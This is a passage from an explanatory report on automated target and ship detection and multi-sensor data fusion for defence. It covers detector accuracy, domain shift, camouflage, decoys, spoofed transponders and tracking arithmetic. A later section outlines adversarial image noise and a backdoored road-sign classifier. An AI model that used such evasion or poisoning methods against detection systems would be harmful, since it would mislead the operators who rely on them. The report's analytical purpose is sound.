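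During training, the model predicts boxes and labels for a tile. A program calculates how far these are from the expert's and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the difference. The team ran through its training tiles 100 times. On a new tile, the trained model outputs boxes, each with a ship type and a confidence score, and the program discards every box that scores below a cut-off. A remaining box counts as correct if it overlaps the expert's box closely enough. The usual measure is

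overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box,

and the team required at least 0.5.

With the cut-off at 0.30, the model found 84% of the vessels in the test tiles, and 85% of its detections were correct. It mislabelled the type of one in seven of the vessels it found. Four types made up 80% of the vessels, while each of the 33 rarest made up less than 1%, so the model had few examples of most types.

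The team then converted the model to simpler arithmetic to suit the satellite's hardware. With the same cut-off, missed vessels rose from 267 to 394 and false alarms fell from 236 to 198. The converted model gave lower scores to three-quarters of the vessels that both versions found, so more vessels fell below the cut-off. If the satellite sends down only a small picture of each detection, lowering the cut-off to 0.10 reduces the share of vessels missed from 24% to 17%, but increases the share of transmitted data wasted on false alarms from 17% to 28%.

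A cut-off therefore applies to only one version of a model, and whoever updates the model has to choose it again. The choice also depends on the consequences of each error, because staff on the ground can delete a picture of a wave mistaken for a ship but cannot recover a picture of a ship that the satellite never sent.

Labels can also come from a second sensor instead of an expert. *Sea-Scan* (Tian, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used a fibre-optic cable between Wales and Dublin as a 120-kilometre listening device, since noise from a passing ship very slightly stretches the fibre. Its labels came from transponder reports of when and where ships had crossed the cable. To trigger an alert, the system's score must pass a high threshold, stay above a lower one for a set time and rise gradually, which rules out sudden bangs. In the test, the system detected 444 of 454 crossings and gave 9 false alarms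 in 454 quiet periods. Six of the ten misses were more than 85 kilometres along the cable, where the signal is noisier.

These labels were flawed because "quiet" only meant that no ship within ten kilometres was reporting its position. When the team ran the system over all 4,343 quiet periods, it flagged 42, and a manual check found tones typical of ships in them. Some of the nine false alarms may therefore have been real ships with their transponders off, like the *Corvina*, though the noise is the only evidence that they were there.

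### When unusual does not mean hostile

Nobody has thousands of labelled recordings of ships sabotaging cables to train software on. For rare threats like this, software often looks for departures from a normal pattern, a method called anomaly detection. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of abnormal behaviour that transponder data can reveal: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming close to another vessel and entering a forbidden zone. A storm, an engine fault or a full harbour could explain most of them. The other domains have the same problem. An aircraft off its planned route may be avoiding a thunderstorm, and a satellite that leaves its predicted orbit may be making a routine correction.

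*A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses an algorithm called an isolation forest to narrow a search for unusual activity in 500,000 ship position reports. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values, for example of speed or position, until each report is alone. Unusual reports take fewer splits to separate. The researchers flagged the most unusual 2%, about 10,000 reports. They then cut these to ten by applying rules based on knowledge of shipping, such as checking for unusually long gaps between messages.

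The researchers set the first stage to flag 2% of reports, so it would have flagged 10,000 even if every ship had behaved perfectly. The ten reports that remained are the strangest in the data, but that does not confirm that they were incidents. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues for this reason that definitions of an anomaly should come from knowledge of shipping, not from rarity alone. It also separates odd behaviour by one ship from dangerous encounters between ships, because two tracks can each look ordinary until someone compares them.

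Some of that knowledge comes from the law. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* that international rules require a transponder on passenger ships, and on other ships above 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages or 500 otherwise. A small fishing boat that broadcasts nothing may not be breaking any rule. Their software therefore estimates each ship's tonnage from a radar image before treating a missing signal as suspicious. On the team's own test images, the average error in tonnage was 14% when the software had the ship's true length and width, but 58% when it had to estimate those too. That is accurate enough to judge whether a ship as large as the *Corvina* must carry a transponder, but not a ship near the legal limit.

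On computer networks, anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag the rest. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, notes that these detectors tend to raise false alarms over rare but harmless behaviour. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) adds that every network is different and keeps changing as people connect new devices and install new applications, so a model of normal traffic goes out of date. Real attacks are also extremely rare among the alerts, making up about 0.01% of the daily total at one large security centre, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

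### Maven's accuracy figures from 2024

The best-known accuracy figures for a military detector are now dated. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times recounted in March 2026 that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These numbers measure how often the software identified an object correctly. They don't show the false alarm rate on empty ground, how long each side took, how well an analyst does with the software's help, or which kind of error was most common. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, treats locating a possible target and identifying it as separate stages, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other.

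An accuracy percentage also depends heavily on the task. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm, which searched video from small ScanEagle drones, could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. Sorting objects in drone video into a few broad categories may be easier than the task in the later tests, so Maven did not necessarily get worse between the two.

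The Pentagon does not seem to have released a newer figure of this kind, so open research is the best public guide to what detectors can do now.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies allow a comparison of performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained software to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, then tested it on new kinds of terrain. Paltrinieri and colleagues tested their ship detector on a standard collection of satellite radar images, then on a small, coarser set of their own. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector for a single marina's camera.

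In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European companies and institutes tested publicly available detectors on video from military sites in France and Norway. The video had never been public, so no model could have trained on it. In another TNO study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues ran one general-purpose image model on vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes how Cantone and colleagues trained four classifiers on one dataset of company network traffic and tested them on three others.

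Some of these studies report average precision, a score that combines precision with the share of objects found across all possible cut-offs. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Task | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a vehicle in a radar image (Shaya) | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Finding ships in satellite radar images (Paltrinieri and colleagues) | 85.9% average precision | 67% average precision |
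| Finding boats with one marina's camera (*Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection*) | 94.8% average precision | Not reported |
| Finding people and vehicles in military video (Liezenga and colleagues) | Not reported | 29.3% average precision for the best detector |
| Naming vehicles in three videos from Ukraine (Alblas and colleagues) | Not reported | 81%, 45% and 88% correct |
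| Recognising attacks in network traffic (Cantone and colleagues) | Nearly perfect | No better than chance |

The measures differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row. The 29.3% understates performance because the people who labelled the video drew boxes around the whole tank, including the gun barrel, while models trained on civilian pictures sometimes left the barrel out. The boxes could then overlap too little, so a tank that the software had found counted as an error. A detector trained on military footage should do better. But under a stricter version of the same score, no model exceeded 10% on small objects seen from the air, meaning those less than about 32 pixels across, the size a vehicle appears from a high-flying drone.

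Crowding also makes ships harder to track. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software on a satellite that matches ships between successive images. It made no false matches in scenes of moderate traffic off Long Beach, but did less well in crowded anchorages, where one ship may replace another of the same size.

UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian software detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but that speed doesn't show whether the detections are correct.

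### Why accuracy falls in the field

Software can score well on tests by recognizing the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle, as Shaya's experiments show. The standard collection of military radar images, MSTAR, contains ten types of vehicle, and modern software names the type correctly in about 99% of test images. Shaya blacked out the vehicles, leaving only a thin frame of ground around each, and trained and tested the software again. It still named 73% correctly, where guessing would give 10%, because the ground around each type of vehicle looks alike in the training and test images.

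The same thing happened with the newer, 40-vehicle collection. Using the background alone, the software was 76% accurate on familiar terrain but only 7% accurate on new terrain. When Shaya hid the background and left only the vehicle, accuracy on new terrain rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background had been causing some of the errors, but most remained without it.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the radar's viewing angle. Software trained at a single angle was 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. When the closest training images were 15 degrees from the test angle, accuracy averaged 57%, and at 45 degrees it was 26%. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. An aircraft flying higher or closer than planned can therefore reduce the software's accuracy even if nothing on the ground has changed.

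A new enemy vehicle could also appear on an analyst's screen under the name of an old one. In one test, Shaya gave the software images of most vehicles at the test angle but left a few out. The software correctly identified the omitted vehicles only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It usually mistook them for one of the vehicles it had seen. At the marina, the detector sometimes missed larger ships of kinds absent from its training pictures, and sun glare also caused misses.

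Alblas and colleagues list bad weather, camouflage, smoke and objects that partly hide the target as further causes. *SULAND v2* (2026), on finding landmines from drones and ground robots, adds soil, vegetation, shadows, slope and season. Many of these change together. A winter test in Norway differs from a summer test in France in light, ground cover and vehicles, so one low score isn't enough to tell which of them caused it. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with the standard aerial image collections.

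Some of the apparent fall in accuracy comes from earlier tests that were too easy. Campos notes that a single attack on a network can produce thousands of almost identical connections. Researchers often shuffle all the connections before dividing them into training and test data, which puts near-copies of the same attack in both. Campos instead kept each attack together and tested the software only on attacks it had not seen, using day boundaries where the data did not mark where an attack began and ended. Performance dropped, and software trained on one dataset performed poorly even on closely related ones. A buyer can ask any vendor whether the test data came from a different place, day and enemy operation than the training data.

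Confidence scores give little protection against these failures. In 2021 an experimental targeting program of the US Air Force was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. The arithmetic behind many classifiers helps to explain how this can happen. The model calculates a raw score *z* for each type of object it knows and converts the scores into confidence with the formula

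confidence in type *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

Suppose a model classifies vehicles into three types. A clear picture of a tank gives raw scores of 4, 1 and 1, and the confidence in "tank" is 0.91. An unfamiliar vehicle matches all three types badly, with scores of −6, −9 and −9, but the confidence in "tank" is again 0.91 because it depends only on the differences between the scores. An alert threshold high enough to remove the false "tank" would also remove the real one.

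### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

An enemy can cause both kinds of error deliberately. Camouflage adds misses, and decoys add false alarms.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles have to move in the open. This is a developer's estimate, not a controlled test result, but Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones and has no obvious reason to understate their abilities. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone firms Military Times interviewed.

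In 2026 Russian forces began painting bold stripes on military trucks to confuse Ukrainian drones. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who explains that the trucks no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. The lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that the software depends on a few specific features and fails when they change. Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly, since Ukraine can retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Russia can then change the paint. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* also reports that experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly.

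Thermal cameras may make the stripes even less effective. UNITED24 Media, citing Defense Express, says a paint pattern does not affect them, but RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the paint might itself reduce a truck's heat signature or come with thermal camouflage. None of these accounts includes a count of striped trucks that escaped detection, so the size of the effect is unknown.

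Decoys can imitate a target's heat and radio signals as well as its appearance. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, describes a drone operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of which are real. The others are heat sources, a plywood and canvas model of a vehicle and false radio transmitters. The article praises the Russian operator for identifying the decoys. That claim is hard to verify, but the description is useful evidence of what such decoys imitate. Russia uses simpler decoys too, including dummy soldiers in trenches, according to Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026).

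Radio deception does not require a model. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first job at a command post in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because he knew that Russian forces were listening. Software that detects and locates transmitters would have correctly reported his, because the transmission was real and only the message was false.

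Ships can also deceive by broadcasting a false position or name. A transponder broadcasts whatever position and name it receives, and the system has no built-in way to verify them. In June 2021, public tracking sites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a webcam showed both moored in Odesa. A careful captain of the *Corvina* might therefore keep the transponder on and broadcast a position ten kilometres from the cable. A rule that flags only silent ships would miss this. Comparing the broadcasts with radar would reveal that no ship is at the reported position and that a ship elsewhere has no matching broadcast.

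False satellite-navigation signals complicate that comparison. They can make a ship's transponder report the wrong position, so a false position alone does not prove that the crew is lying. They can also make the sensor's own platform miscalculate its position, so a drone may identify a tank correctly but mark it in the wrong village.

### Altered images and tampered training data

An attacker who can change a digital picture may not need to disguise the object in it. In a well-known 2014 experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda with noise too faint for a person to notice, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. *Analytics for Autonomous C4ISR within e-Government*, a 2020 paper by the US Air Force researchers Bihl and Talbert, uses the same confusion as an example of how software fails on data outside its training. The panda attack is harder to carry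 out in war because the enemy needs access to the image between the camera and the software. Patterns painted on a real vehicle don't require that access, but they have to work from many distances and angles.

Tampering with training data can compromise a system long before anyone uses it. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally, except that it usually read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal such a trigger, because none of the test pictures would contain the sticker. In a military system, the trigger might be a marking that makes the software ignore a missile launcher.

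Attackers can also deceive anomaly detectors by a slower method that requires no access to the data. Campos notes that these detectors can learn to treat malicious activity as normal traffic. An intruder who starts with small transfers and gradually increases them may teach the system to accept large ones, much as Egypt's yearly exercises accustomed Israel to troops at the canal.

Accidental errors in data can go unnoticed for years. Researchers have used one popular collection of network attacks since 2017, but Campos explains that its processing software split some connections wrongly and mislabelled others. Liu and colleagues published a corrected version in 2022. If accidental errors can survive in public data that many specialists use, an enemy's careful changes to a secret collection may be even harder to find. New collections are also harder to check because of their size. Hale (2026),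 in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from Ukraine, which would take one person 57 years to watch day and night.

### Defences and their measured effect

The most obvious defence is to use several types of sensor, because each one gives the enemy another signal to imitate. A plywood tank gives off no engine heat, and a false transponder message makes no noise in the water. The cable off Dublin detected 42 possible ships that were missing from transponder data. However, the Ukrainian decoys combined shape, heat and radio signals, so agreement between three sensors is weaker evidence of a real target when the enemy knows what all three measure. None of these studies measured how much a second or third sensor reduces successful deception in war.

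Retraining has modest benefits. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities. For one model, average precision on military video from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but on video from the ground it fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. A force that retrains its software for a new front should therefore test it again on the old one. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, adapted detectors to new regions with less detailed labels than usual. Its method improved average precision by 4% to 23% over detectors trained only on the original region.

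A larger model with more general training is not a reliable substitute. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It was right only 16.8% of the time on new terrain, and on familiar data it relied on the background even more than the ordinary model did. This test covered only one such model and one training method, and an official test on the same images had ranked the two models in the opposite order, though both did badly in both tests.

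Checking the source of data means recording who collected each image, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. Goudemant and colleagues gave every vessel an identifier that links it to its original photograph and to every tile that contains it, so anyone who finds a wrong label can trace all the copies. Digital signatures can prove that nobody altered a file after the sensor recorded it, but a genuine video of a decoy would also pass. These measures make tampering easier to trace, but nobody has measured their effect on detection accuracy.

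Developers can also search for weak spots before the enemy finds them. Alblas and colleagues used a model that processes both images and text to group test images by their surroundings and describe what each group has in common. A developer can then see, for instance, that most errors occur in snow. In a trial with photographs of dogs, the method picked out images to which the team had added artificial rain, snow or blur. It worked less well on military vehicles, where the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the team concluded that the method could speed up human checking but not yet replace it.

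## Combining reports from five domains into one picture

Several sensors are harder to fool than one, but the defender benefits only if software or staff combine their reports correctly. Combining them badly can be worse than keeping them separate, because an operator who sees one seemingly precise position on the map, instead of two rough ones, can't tell that the sensors disagreed.

Engineers usually divide the work into levels, following a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a committee that oversaw American defence research. A 2004 revision, *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, sorts the levels mainly by what each one estimates.

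| JDL level | What it covers | In the case of the *Corvina* |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signals | Features within the raw data | A train of radar pulses; a bright patch in a satellite image |
| 1: objects | Where one object is, how it moves and what it is | A 140-metre cargo ship heading east at 10 knots |
| 2: situation | How objects relate to each other | The ship is above a data cable, and a second ship is waiting nearby |
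| 3: impact | What the situation could do to one's own side | An island could lose most of its internet connection |
| 4: process | How the system manages its own sensors and software | The next satellite pass should cover the strait again |

Software can work on the levels in any order, and it can analyze one ship at several levels at once. Levels 0 and 1 rest on mathematics that engineers have used for decades. Llinas and colleagues say the higher levels are harder to automate because they depend on reasoning and inference.

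### Aligning times and places

Before software can compare two reports, it has to express both in the same coordinates and work out when each sensor took its measurement. Using the arrival time instead can put a ship in the wrong place. If the radar satellite photographs the strait at 02:50 and the picture reaches headquarters at 02:54, the *Corvina*, travelling at 10 knots (about 5 metres a second), will have moved 1,200 metres. Software that treats the picture as current will put the ship that far behind its real position, perhaps on the wrong side of the cable.

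*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook whose methods apply to ships as well as driverless cars, recommends keeping a short history of past estimates. When the late picture arrives, the software corrects its estimate for 02:50 and recalculates everything since, using the later reports again. The history has to be longer than the usual delay. If a report is older than the history, the software can discard it or use it with a larger margin of error. In the textbook's example, a vehicle receives satellite-navigation fixes 0.3 seconds late and keeps one second of history. A headquarters that receives satellite images after minutes and agents' reports after days needs a much longer history.

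Positions need the same care. A coastal radar that points half a degree off will misplace a ship 20 kilometres away by about 175 metres. The offset is the same on every sweep, so averaging sweeps doesn't remove the error. Software can estimate this offset along with the ships' positions, for example by comparing the radar's readings with transponder reports from ferries whose positions are well known. Gammelli and colleagues add that temperature, wear and software updates all shift a sensor's calibration, so engineers need to measure it repeatedly.

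### Deciding which reports concern the same ship

Gammelli and colleagues write that matching reports to objects is the most fragile part of the process in many systems. The usual method is to predict where a known object should be and look for a report nearby.

Suppose the coastal radar breaks down at 02:40. At that moment the software's estimate of the *Corvina*'s position along its course has a standard deviation of 100 metres, which means that about 68% of such estimates fall within 100 metres of the truth. Its estimate of the speed is 5 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten minutes later the software expects the ship 3,000 metres further on, but with a larger error:

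√(100² + (0.5 × 600)²) ≈ 316 metres.

The satellite's position error is 200 metres. If the ship in the picture is the *Corvina*, the gap between prediction and report should have a standard deviation of √(316² + 200²), or about 374 metres. The software ignores any report outside a set limit, which engineers call a gate. A gate wide enough to accept 99% of true matches extends about 960 metres either side of the prediction.

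Suppose the picture shows two ships inside the gate, one 400 metres ahead of the prediction and one 600 metres behind it. If one of them is the *Corvina*, the ship nearer the prediction is only about twice as likely to be it, judging by position alone. Other clues can settle which ship it is, such as a measured length of 140 metres for one and 90 metres for the other.

After a wrong match, the track jumps to the wrong ship, the next prediction starts from there, and a trawler may be given the *Corvina*'s record of switching off its transponder. Such mistakes are more likely in busy waters. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 tracks with 20 reports, so the software uses gates to rule out nearly all of them. Some trackers also keep several plausible pairings until later reports favour one. If a map only displays detections from different sensors side by side, the user has to match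 them by eye.

### Updating the position

Once the software has matched two reports, it averages them and gives the more precise one more weight. The weights depend on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation *σ*. For two independent position reports *x*₁ and *x*₂,

combined position = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

combined variance = 1 / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

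If both reports have a standard deviation of 200 metres, the combined position is the midpoint between them, with a standard deviation of about 141 metres. If the standard deviations are 100 and 200 metres, the better report gets 80% of the weight and the combined standard deviation is about 89 metres. Even a poor sensor improves the estimate a little if its stated error is accurate.

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, applies this rule repeatedly to a moving object. It first predicts the object's new position, with an error that has grown since the last report. It then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the next report. In the strait at 02:50, the prediction has an error of 316 metres and the satellite report has an error of 200 metres, so the satellite report gets 71% of the weight. The estimate moves 286 of the 400 metres towards the position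 the satellite reported, and its error shrinks to 169 metres.

Someone has to specify in the filter how sharply the object might turn or change speed. If they set this too low, the estimate lags behind a turning ship, and correct reports may start to fall outside the gate. Setting it too high lets stray echoes pull the track off course.

The gaps between predictions and reports can also help reveal unreliable sensors. If the stated errors are right, about 95% of the gaps should lie within two standard deviations. When one sensor's gaps repeatedly fall outside that range, the sensor may be faulty or an enemy may be feeding it false signals, and the software can automatically give its reports less weight.

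### Updating the identity

The arithmetic for identity is the same as for the five signs before 7 October, discussed earlier. Each piece of evidence has a multiplier, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1% of ships behaving like the *Corvina* are hostile, which is odds of 1 to 99. A coastguard record shows that the ship loitered over another cable last month, and such a record is 20 times likelier for a hostile ship. Just before three o'clock the ship slows to walking pace above the cable, which is 10 times likelier for a hostile one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,

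odds = (1/99) × 20 × 10 ≈ 2.02,

or a probability of about 67%.

The ratios of 20 and 10 are partly guesses, because too few ships have sabotaged cables for anyone to measure how often saboteurs slow down first. With ratios of 10 and 5, the result would be 34%. The two pieces of evidence might also share an innocent cause, such as an engine that has been failing for weeks.

Source reliability matters as much. Llinas and colleagues point out that most common fusion methods treat all sources as equally reliable, which is often wrong. Suppose accurate coastguard files would show loitering for 40% of hostile ships and 2% of innocent ones, which gives the ratio of 20. If the files for one ship in ten instead show loitering or no loitering at random, the ratio drops to 6, and the probability that the *Corvina* is hostile falls from 67% to 38%. The fall is this large because a record of loitering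 is strong evidence only when few innocent ships have one.

Reports can also contradict each other. A port register might show the *Corvina* in dry dock, in which case either the register is wrong or the ship in the strait is using a false name. Llinas and colleagues argue against accepting a report just because it is the newest. They describe keeping every report, including contradictory ones, in one store and the most credible consistent set in another. If the shipyard later confirms that the ship is in dry dock, the software can restore the register entry it had set aside.

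### Inferring intent

No sensor measures intent, so software can only compare what objects are doing with descriptions of what a hostile plan would look like. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places this work at levels 2 and 3, and notes that level 3 was originally called threat assessment.

The descriptions have to be exact. Llinas and colleagues gave the example of a convoy, which a programmer could define as a group of vehicles close together or as a group that must include a lead vehicle. Under the second definition, the software will not report a convoy if trees hide its lead vehicle. They thought such vague definitions were a major reason for slow progress at the higher levels.

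Descriptions drawn from past behaviour also fail against an enemy who does something new. Three years after the attacks of 11 September, the team proposed that analysts first search old data for unexplained patterns, then test whether a pattern holds in other cases, and only then have the fusion software look for it. At the time, most of that work needed analysts' constant attention. Language models can now do some of the searching, but a pattern that fits one plot may also fit thousands of innocent ships.

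Intent can remain unclear even when the facts are known. In October 2023 the container ship *Newnew Polar Bear* dragged its anchor through a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. Finnish investigators recovered the anchor from the seabed. A Chinese inquiry later accepted that the ship had done the damage, but blamed a storm.

### Counting one report twice

The calculations for position and identity assume that the reports are independent. Suppose a patrol boat reports the *Corvina*'s position with a standard deviation of 200 metres. An allied headquarters adds the report to its own picture and sends the result back as an allied track. Software that treats the track as a second observation will display a standard deviation of 141 metres, although the true figure is still 200.

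A search zone based on the displayed error and meant to miss the ship only one time in 20 would actually miss it about one time in six. If the same report arrived ten times, the displayed error would be 63 metres and the zone would miss the ship more than half the time.

The effect can be greater for identity. Suppose an intelligence summary paraphrases the coastguard's loitering record without naming it, and the software counts the summary as new evidence. The odds that the ship is hostile become (1/99) × 20 × 20 × 10, and the probability rises from 67% to about 98%. An officer who would have radioed the ship at 67% might skip the call at 98%, though nobody has learned anything new. Requiring a second sensor's report before alerting anyone does not help if that report is a copy of the first.

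Repetition is the most obvious cause, but Gammelli and colleagues also mention sensors on the same vehicle and estimates that start from the same map. If a drone misjudges its own position by 300 metres, its camera and radar will both put the ship 300 metres off, and they will agree. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of machines that pool their observations.

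How a force organises its network affects the risk of counting the same data twice. If every sensor sends its raw data to one centre, the centre can recognise duplicates, but this takes a lot of bandwidth and the whole picture depends on one site. If each headquarters fuses its own data and sends out only finished tracks, the network carries less data and can survive the loss of a site, but the tracks no longer show which source data they share.

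### Tracing sources and merging cautiously

The most direct safeguard is to attach a record of the original observation to each report and keep it through every later step. When the allied track comes back, the software can detect that it contains the patrol boat's report and count that report only once. Llinas and colleagues consider such records essential to fusion across a network. A related method is for each headquarters to send only what it has learned since its last message, so that old information doesn't circulate again.

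Agencies often hide where a report came from to protect the source, which removes the detail that would expose a duplicate. They could instead label each original observation with a random number, so that analysts could tell when two reports had the same origin without learning anything about the agent or satellite involved. This would work only if everyone who paraphrased a report also copied its number.

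Where nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, software can use covariance intersection, a method that stays safe whatever the overlap. For positions along a line, the formula is

1/combined variance = *w*/*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)/*σ*₂²,

with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make the combined variance as small as possible. For two reports with errors of 200 metres, the answer is 200 metres for any *w*. That is correct if one report is a copy. If they really are independent, it is too cautious, since the midpoint would be good to 141 metres. *State Estimation* (2026) identifies this pessimism as the method's main drawback.

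Along a single line, covariance intersection does no better than keeping the more precise report. It becomes useful when sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose one sensor locates the ship to 100 metres east to west but only 400 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 137 metres in both directions. Treating the two sensors' errors as independent would give 97 metres, which is better if they are independent and dangerously overconfident if they are not. The guarantee also fails if a sensor's reported error is too small, because no method of merging can correct that.

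The check on gaps between prediction and report can reveal two signs of double-counting. Copies of the same report agree more closely than independent reports would, and a truly independent report often lies much further from the estimate than the displayed error suggests.

### Why network data fit badly

The methods above were made for things that have a position and a limited speed, and an intrusion into a computer network has neither. The log may show the internet address the connection came from, but attackers commonly route their traffic through hijacked machines in other countries. A filter also has no speed, such as 5 metres a second, from which to predict where the intruder will be in ten minutes, so it cannot set a gate.

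The target of a cyberattack does have a location. If hackers break into the control room of the company that runs the cable, software could connect the intrusion to the *Corvina* because the control room runs the cable and the ship is above it. Finding this level 2 relationship requires an up-to-date list of which networks control which physical equipment. A military headquarters may not have such a list for private companies.

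Timing, the other obvious clue, is weak evidence when alerts are common. Suppose the cable company's security software raises 12 alerts a day at random times. Even without sabotage, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls within an hour of the moment the *Corvina* went silent. Even if every saboteur worked with a hacker, the coincidence would multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.6. If the company instead sent the military only its most serious alerts, about one a month, the same coincidence would multiply the odds by about 360. Filtering network data before fusing it therefore matters more than connecting every log.

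Cyber events also unfold on different timescales from physical ones. A ship crosses a strait in an hour or two, while an intruder may enter a network months before doing any damage, and the victim may discover the entry weeks after that. Software that records the time of discovery as the time of the intrusion will connect the intrusion to the wrong ships.

An attacker's identity is uncertain too, because attackers can copy each other's tools. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling that of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If rivals can easily imitate a group's code, finding that code is weak evidence that the group was responsible, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

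One attack from the war in Ukraine shows all these difficulties. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, so a map of the damage would have drawn attention to German wind farms as well as Ukraine. Western governments did not publicly blame Russia until 10 May. They may have been confident that Russia was responsible much earlier, but a commander in the first hour of the invasion could not have waited for them to become confident or to say so publicly.

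### Formats, secrecy, broken links and scarce computers

Fusion software can only use reports in a format it can read. In American operations centres, staff often read data from several screens and type them into another system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, calls this the "swivel chair" approach. Retyping is slow, and staff may leave out a position's time, margin of error or source, which the fusion software needs.

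The systems are hard to connect because the armed services bought each one for its own job, often with interfaces that the manufacturer owns. Small differences in format can cause large errors. If one system writes a ship's latitude as 54 degrees 30 minutes and another reads it as 54.30 degrees, the ship's plotted position shifts by 22 kilometres. Officials in the Pentagon's AI office told GAO that they plan to link the department's existing data repositories rather than put all the data in a single one.

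Classification prevents some people from seeing parts of the combined picture. Officials told the auditors about a database that is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but is marked off limits to all foreigners, so Britain and Australia cannot open it. Such markings are difficult to change once applied, even when sharing would serve American interests. Allies also need data-sharing agreements with each other, and a coalition of ten countries has 45 pairs of members. If Australia and Japan, for example, each share data with the United States but not with one another, they cannot use the same network.

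Two officers can then reach different conclusions about the same ship without either making a mistake. An officer allowed to see both the coastguard record and the ship's speed would put the probability that the *Corvina* is hostile at 67%, while an ally allowed to see only the speed would put it at 9%.

Jamming or damage to radio links can leave different places with different pictures. Smagh reported in 2020 that senior officers did not consider American surveillance forces ready to support combat in a highly contested environment. When reports stop, the error in each track grows. With the speed error assumed above, the *Corvina*'s position along a straight course would be uncertain by 1.8 kilometres after an hour. If the ship might have turned, it could be anywhere within 18 kilometres of its last reported position. Once the links are restored, two headquarters that shared a track before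 the break may each send it to the other and count it twice.

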